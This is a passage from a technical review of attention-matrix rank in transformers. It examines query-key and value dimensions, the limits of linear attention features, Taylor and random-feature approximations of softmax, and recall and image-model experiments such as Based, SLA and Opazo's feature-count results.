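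Text probably contains both kinds of task. A vocabulary is finite, which favours narrow heads, but token vectors in later layers combine a lot of information about context and may vary in many directions.

### Shorter keys or shorter values

The BERT experiments changed the dimension of the queries, keys and values together. Wong varied the query-key dimension and the value dimension separately in the 3,947 pairings of layers and databases described earlier. The layers had at most four heads and token vectors of at most six numbers, and the databases contained facts of the form "Astrid born_in Singapore".

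Wong counted an answer as correct only if it had a probability of at least 0.95. By this measure, longer values raised accuracy more than longer queries and keys did. When the sum of the two dimensions was fixed, moving dimensions from the queries and keys to the values always helped. Longer queries and keys helped most when the values were very short. With longer values, they stopped helping and eventually lowered accuracy somewhat.

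However, the task can be solved with very simple scores. The model sees two tokens, such as "Astrid" and "born_in", and the last token can only divide its attention between them. In an example that Wong worked out by hand, all the scores are equal and the model relies entirely on the values. The result is therefore weak evidence about heads that must find one token among thousands. Wong suggests testing the same trade-off in language models to see whether a smaller query-key dimension harms other abilities.

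*More Value per Key* (2026) reports that the developers of Sigma, a language model, scaled the query, key and value dimensions differently during pretraining and found that shrinking the keys worked better than shrinking the values. The small story models described earlier also lost relatively little performance when their queries and keys had only two dimensions.

*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) reduces the memory that models use to store the keys and values of earlier tokens while generating text by 45% to 53%. In models with 128 million to 6.3 billion parameters, the method also gave the lowest test loss of the designs compared. It exploits similarities between the keys and values of different heads, so it shows that heads duplicate one another but doesn't show how many dimensions each head needs.

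*Customizing the Inductive Biases* suggests that language modelling doesn't seem to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck. Its language models instead use the multi-level idea to compare nearby tokens in more detail than distant ones. With inputs of 1,024 characters and a head dimension of 64, a head uses 32 dimensions to compare tokens in different halves of the input, and all 64 only for tokens in the same block of eight. On average, it uses about 38 dimensions per pair of tokens. At every model size tested, these models predicted text better than standard ones for the same amount of computation.

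This suggests that attention between distant tokens requires fewer than 64 dimensions in small models trained on characters. But the design also raises the maximum rank of the score matrix from 64 in a standard head to 808, because each block has its own additional queries and keys. The improvement could come from the computation saved on distant pairs, the more varied scores among nearby tokens, or both.

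## Experiments that replace the exponential

Linear attention computes its weights without the exponential, so comparing it with softmax attention can show what the exponential contributes. The two also differ in memory and in how sharply they can attend, and most published comparisons change several of these properties at once.

### How linear attention caps the rank

Linear attention converts every query and key into a list of m numbers, called features, with some function φ. The weights are the dot products of these features, divided by their row sum:

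A_ij = φ(q_i) · φ(k_j) / (φ(q_i) · φ(k_1) + … + φ(q_i) · φ(k_n))

Without a mask, the numerators form the product of an n-by-m table and an m-by-n table, so A has rank at most m. Some models leave out the division, which doesn't change the rank but means the output is no longer an average of the values. The exponential can also be written as a dot product of features, but only with infinitely many features, as *GatedFWA* (2025) shows using the exponential series.

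Linear attention is popular because it needs little compute and memory. With a causal mask, a head keeps only two running totals, the sum of φ(k_j)v_jᵀ and the sum of φ(k_j) over the tokens so far. With m features and values of length d_v, that is m(d_v + 1) numbers at any input length, whereas a softmax head stores every earlier key and value. The number of features therefore sets both the rank limit and the memory size.

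### Why a sharp pattern needs so many features

The best rank-64 approximation of the ideal previous-token matrix for 1,024 tokens captures only about 6% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, because almost all of its singular values are equal.

A similar limit applies to the attention weights. Without a mask, a linear head with m non-negative features can give the previous token an average weight of at most about m/n. Reordering the columns of A so that each token's target lies on the diagonal keeps the rows non-negative and summing to one, so no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in size. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, so their sum is at most m, and the diagonal entries have the same sum.

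For m = 64 and n = 1,024, the average weight is at most 6.3%. A head can reach about this level by dividing the tokens into 64 groups of 16 and spreading each token's attention evenly over its predecessor's group. A softmax head with two-dimensional keys can reach 99% if its scores are large enough.

Low-rank tables can still come close to the identity matrix in every single entry. Nearly perpendicular vectors provide such a table with a rank of order log(n)/ε² for an error of ε. Alon proves that this is almost the best possible: for ε between 1/√n and 1/2, a table with 1s on the diagonal and entries of size at most ε elsewhere has rank at least a constant times

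log(n) / (ε² log(1/ε))

The proof starts from a simpler inequality. The diagonal sums to n, which is at most the sum of the singular values. If the rank is r, that sum is at most √r times the square root of the sum of squared entries. Therefore

r ≥ n / (1 + (n−1)ε²)

Alon states this for symmetric tables, and *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (Opazo, 2026) shows that symmetry isn't necessary. For 1,024 tokens and ε = 0.1, the rank must be at least 92. For 131,072 tokens, squaring the entries first shows that the rank must be at least 136, while nearly perpendicular vectors achieve a rank of about 4,700.

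These tables cannot serve as attention weights. Attention weights are non-negative and sum to one in each row. If each target's weight is also at least 0.9, the rank must be at least 0.9n, by the eigenvalue argument. The approximating table can have logarithmic rank only because it can have negative entries or rows that sum to much more than one.

### High rank without sharp attention

Having enough features for full rank doesn't guarantee sharp attention. We can replace the exponential with the first three terms of its series, 1 + s + s²/2, which is positive for every score s. For d = 64, this gives 2,145 features, enough to allow full rank with 1,024 tokens.

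With 1,024 random keys in 64 dimensions and β = 13, softmax gives a typical target 99% of the attention. The quadratic gives the target a weight of 98.5 before normalization and the average competitor 2.3, so the target receives about 4% of the total. Raising β can increase this share only to about 6%, because the squares of all scores grow at the same rate. A series up to the fourth power can reach about 58%. The attention matrix can have full rank in all these cases, so the difference comes from how much more weight each function gives the highest score.

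*Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation* (Heinsen and Kozachkov, 2026) uses the first four terms of the exponential's Taylor series, up to s³/6. Storing each distinct product of coordinates only once leaves C(d+3, 3) features, or 47,905 for d = 64. With values of length 64, the running totals contain about 3.1 million numbers. A softmax head stores more than this only when the input is longer than about 24,000 tokens.

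On inputs of up to 100,000 tokens, they found errors about the same size as the rounding error in a 16-bit number format. They find this unsurprising because the coefficient of the fourth term is that small. But that coefficient multiplies the cube of the dot product, which can be very large. For a score of 13, the four terms add up to 465, while the exponential is about 442,000. For scores below about −1.6, the four-term sum is negative, so it can produce negative weights. Four terms may be accurate enough for heads with small scores, but they can't reproduce a head that relies on a score of 13.

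Random features have a similar problem. *Data-Aware Random Feature Kernel for Transformers* (2026) describes the positive random features of Performer, an efficient transformer. Their dot product equals exp(q · k) on average, and its variance relative to the squared mean is

(exp(|q + k|²) − 1) / m

for m independent features. If a query equals its key and their score is 13, the exponent is 52. It would take more than 10²² features to make the typical error as small as the exponential itself. Random features work well for small scores, where attention is spread out.

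### What changes under a causal mask

Masked linear attention has full exact rank as long as every token gives itself some weight, as Su pointed out. The mask also removes the 6% limit, and two features are enough for a sharp previous-token head. Give odd-numbered tokens the key features (10^j, 0), where j is the position, and even-numbered tokens (0, 10^j). Each query selects the feature used by its predecessor. The current token then gets no weight, the previous token gets 99%, and the token three steps back gets about 1%. (The first token needs a query that selects its own feature.)

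These features soon become too large for a computer to store, but the head can instead get the same weights by multiplying its running totals by 1/10 at every step. Many linear models include this kind of decay.

The mask doesn't help an induction head in this way. If a sequence of 512 random tokens occurs twice, 511 of the tokens that the head should select while processing the second copy are in the first copy. The mask doesn't affect the part of A that links the second copy to the first, so this part has rank at most m, with or without decay. By the eigenvalue argument, the average weight on the correct tokens is at most 12.5% for 64 features and 30% for 153. Later layers may still recover the right answer from such weights, for example if the value vectors are nearly perpendicular.

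### Recall in Based

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether linear attention can look up earlier information. Its architecture, Based, uses the quadratic series for attention over the whole input and exact softmax attention within a 64-token window. Each query and key has only 16 numbers, to limit the number of distinct features to 153.

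After training on the same 10 billion tokens of text, with about 1.3 billion parameters each, Based reached a perplexity of 7.43 and a standard transformer reached 7.26. But on FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, Based scored 24.4 against the transformer's 73.2. The gap was smaller on SQuAD, at 30.5 against 36.2. Average perplexity evidently reflects little of the accuracy lost by replacing softmax, because few tokens in ordinary text require looking up a fact from earlier in the text.

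Arora and colleagues then varied the design in models with about 360 million parameters. The standard design includes short convolutions, which mix each token with its immediate neighbours.

| Version | Features | Perplexity | FDA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 153 | 8.65 | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| Shorter queries and keys | 45 | 8.77 | 12.8 | 22.4 |
| Longer queries and keys | 325 | 8.58 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
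| Longer still | 561 | 8.56 | 12.9 | 26.7 |
| No decay | 153 | 8.65 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| No short convolutions | 153 | 8.74 | 2.4 | 18.9 |
| No exact window | 153 | 8.91 | 10.2 | 24.5 |
| No window or convolutions | 325 | 9.49 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

More features lowered perplexity steadily but had no consistent effect on FDA scores, which are probably noisy. Removing the window and the convolutions from the model with 325 features raised perplexity by 0.91, over four times the difference between the models with 45 and 561 features. Removing the decay left perplexity unchanged but greatly reduced both recall scores. The window, convolutions and decay don't affect the number of features, so the rank limit on linear attention explains only a small part of the variation between these models.

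The comparison of feature counts doesn't isolate rank either, since more features also mean more memory and longer queries and keys. Arora and colleagues tested how well several architectures recall the number paired with each letter after reading a list of up to 256 pairs, such as "A 4 B 3". Within each architecture, a larger memory almost always improved accuracy. They also prove that any model that reads its input step by step needs a memory proportional to the input length for this task, if the numbers in memory are bounded. The proof covers models such as Mamba that don't use attention, so it doesn't depend on the rank of an attention matrix.

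Comparing feature maps with similar numbers of features is a fairer test of the series itself. CosFormer, another form of linear attention, had a perplexity of 8.82 with 128 features, slightly worse than the series, which had 8.65 with 153. CosFormer scored lower than the series on FDA (9.1) and higher on SQuAD (27.9). Imitating the exponential near zero therefore seems to help little beyond the benefit of having more features, at least when an exact window handles nearby tokens.

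### Raising the rank of the outputs

Fan, Huang and He (2024), in *Breaking the Low-Rank Dilemma of Linear Attention*, attribute the weakness of linear attention in image models mainly to the low rank of its outputs. They measured this rank in DeiT-T, a small model that divides each image into 196 patches. A head's output has one row per patch and 64 columns, so its rank can't exceed 64 with any kind of attention. The outputs of four existing forms of linear attention had clearly lower rank than those of softmax attention.

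An attention matrix of rank 64 can produce outputs of rank 64, so the extra rank that the exponential makes possible doesn't explain the difference in output rank. The accuracy results don't support the explanation well either. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, DeiT-T scored 72.2% with softmax. Two of the four linear methods did better, at 72.9% and 74.1%, despite their lower-rank outputs.

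Fan and colleagues' own method reached 75.1%. It gives each patch an importance weight and multiplies each output entry by entry with a transformed copy of the patch's own vector. The importance weights only rescale the columns of the attention matrix, so they leave its exact rank unchanged. (The paper also gives an example in which two rank-one matrices supposedly add up to one of rank 3, but the sum shown has rank 2.)

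Fan and colleagues removed the importance weights from another of their models while keeping its size and computation the same. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.1% and its object-detection score from 47.3 to 43.7, so the weights are clearly useful. But they also change which patches contribute most. Replacing the content-dependent weights in DeiT-T with weights that were the same for every image reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. The method therefore can't separate the effect of rank from the benefit of choosing informative patches.

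*Fast and Accurate Image Restoration and Generation with Rank Enhanced Linear Attention* (2025) raises the rank by adding a convolution to linear attention, and reports much better results. High rank is easy to add this way, since even a convolution that only moves every token by one position is a matrix of rank n − 1. But the convolution also mixes neighbouring parts of the image, which could explain the improvement even if the higher rank did not contribute.

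### Large and small weights in a video model

If a few large weights account for most of the rank, a model could compute those exactly and use linear attention for the rest. *SLA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to Wan2.1, a video model that processes about 30,000 tokens at once. In a typical attention matrix, only 8.1% of the weights were above the average of 1/n. Keeping only these weights gave an output error of about 33%, so the small weights matter collectively.

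The largest 8% of the weights had a stable rank comparable to that of the whole matrix, while the remaining 92% had a very low stable rank. But a matrix can have a very low stable rank even if a few directions approximate it poorly. For example, if all entries are independent random numbers between 0 and 1/n, the stable rank is about 1.3. Their average produces one large singular value, but a quarter of the matrix's squared size is spread over all the other directions. The measurement therefore shows that the small weights are fairly even, but it doesn't show that a linear head could reproduce them.

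Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps with different kinds of attention.

| Attention | Share of weights computed exactly | Visual quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100% | 76.8 |
| Linear only | 0% | 0.04 |
| Largest weights only | 15% | 64.0 |
| Simple sum of linear and exact attention | 10% | 29.7 |
| SLA | 5% | 77.0 |

SLA computes the largest 5% of the attention weights exactly, uses linear attention for the middle 85% and skips the smallest 10%. It passes the linear output through a learned matrix before adding it to the exact output. SLA matched full softmax, but adding the two outputs without the matrix did worse than using the exact part alone, so the model must learn how to combine them. Zhang and colleagues describe the linear part as a learned compensation rather than an approximation of the missing weights.

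The near-total failure of linear attention alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had learned to use softmax and had only a short time to adapt. A model trained with linear attention from the beginning might do much better.

### Varying the number of features alone

Opazo comes closest to isolating rank, with a task that needs very little memory. Each token is a list of b zeros and ones, and the overlap of two tokens is the number of places where both have a 1. For each token, the head must find its smallest overlap with any token in the input, including itself.

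Softmax can do this with scores of −β times the overlap. For three tokens, a β of ln 6, or about 1.8, keeps the error below one half, so rounding gives the exact answer. The table of scores for all 2^b possible tokens has rank b, while the table of their exponentials has rank 2^b. The second table has this rank because each exponential is a product with one factor per place, and the factors for a single place form a 2-by-2 matrix of rank 2.

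Any linear head with non-negative weights also needs exponentially many features, if its output passes through a readout that is linear for each query. Opazo proves this by comparing three inputs. Suppose token x has no overlap with y and an overlap of 3 with z. The correct answers for x are then

- 0 for the input x, y, y
- 3 for the input x, z, z
- 0 for the input x, y, z

Before division by the total weight, the head's result for the third input is the average of its results for the other two. To keep the third answer close to 0, x must give y more than twice as much weight as it gives z. Repeating the argument for increasingly large overlaps shows that each step requires another factor of two. For a suitable set of tokens, the weights then form a table close to the identity matrix, so the table must have high rank by the inequality above.

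With two tokens, one feature is enough. It is also enough for inputs of any length if the readout can be any function and arithmetic is exact, because a single number can encode the whole input. The theorem therefore limits what a simple readout can extract, but doesn't show that linear attention loses the information.

Opazo trained heads on 1,272 three-token inputs made from 24-bit tokens. The heads could use any values and any readout that is linear for each query, as in the theorem. Their features had to be positive, which is stricter than the theorem's requirement of non-negative weights. In theory, a head needs at least 9 features to solve the task. A hand-built head solved it with 15, but trained heads with 15 failed. All five trained heads with 32 features succeeded. Some of the features that linear attention needs in practice may therefore only make training easier.

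A second experiment tested heads on new combinations of tokens. The smallest tested number of features that gave 90% accuracy rose from 8 for inputs of 8 tokens to 16 for 12 tokens and 64 for 16 tokens. Softmax heads succeeded in every run. Opazo used longer tokens and more comparisons for the longer inputs, so we can't tell which of these changes caused the rise. An attention matrix over 16 tokens has rank at most 16, which 16 features already allow, so the rank limit on individual attention matrices can't be why heads with 16 or 32 features failed. These heads had to compare many different tokens with the same features, and the rank of the table over all possible tokens is a better measure of that difficulty.
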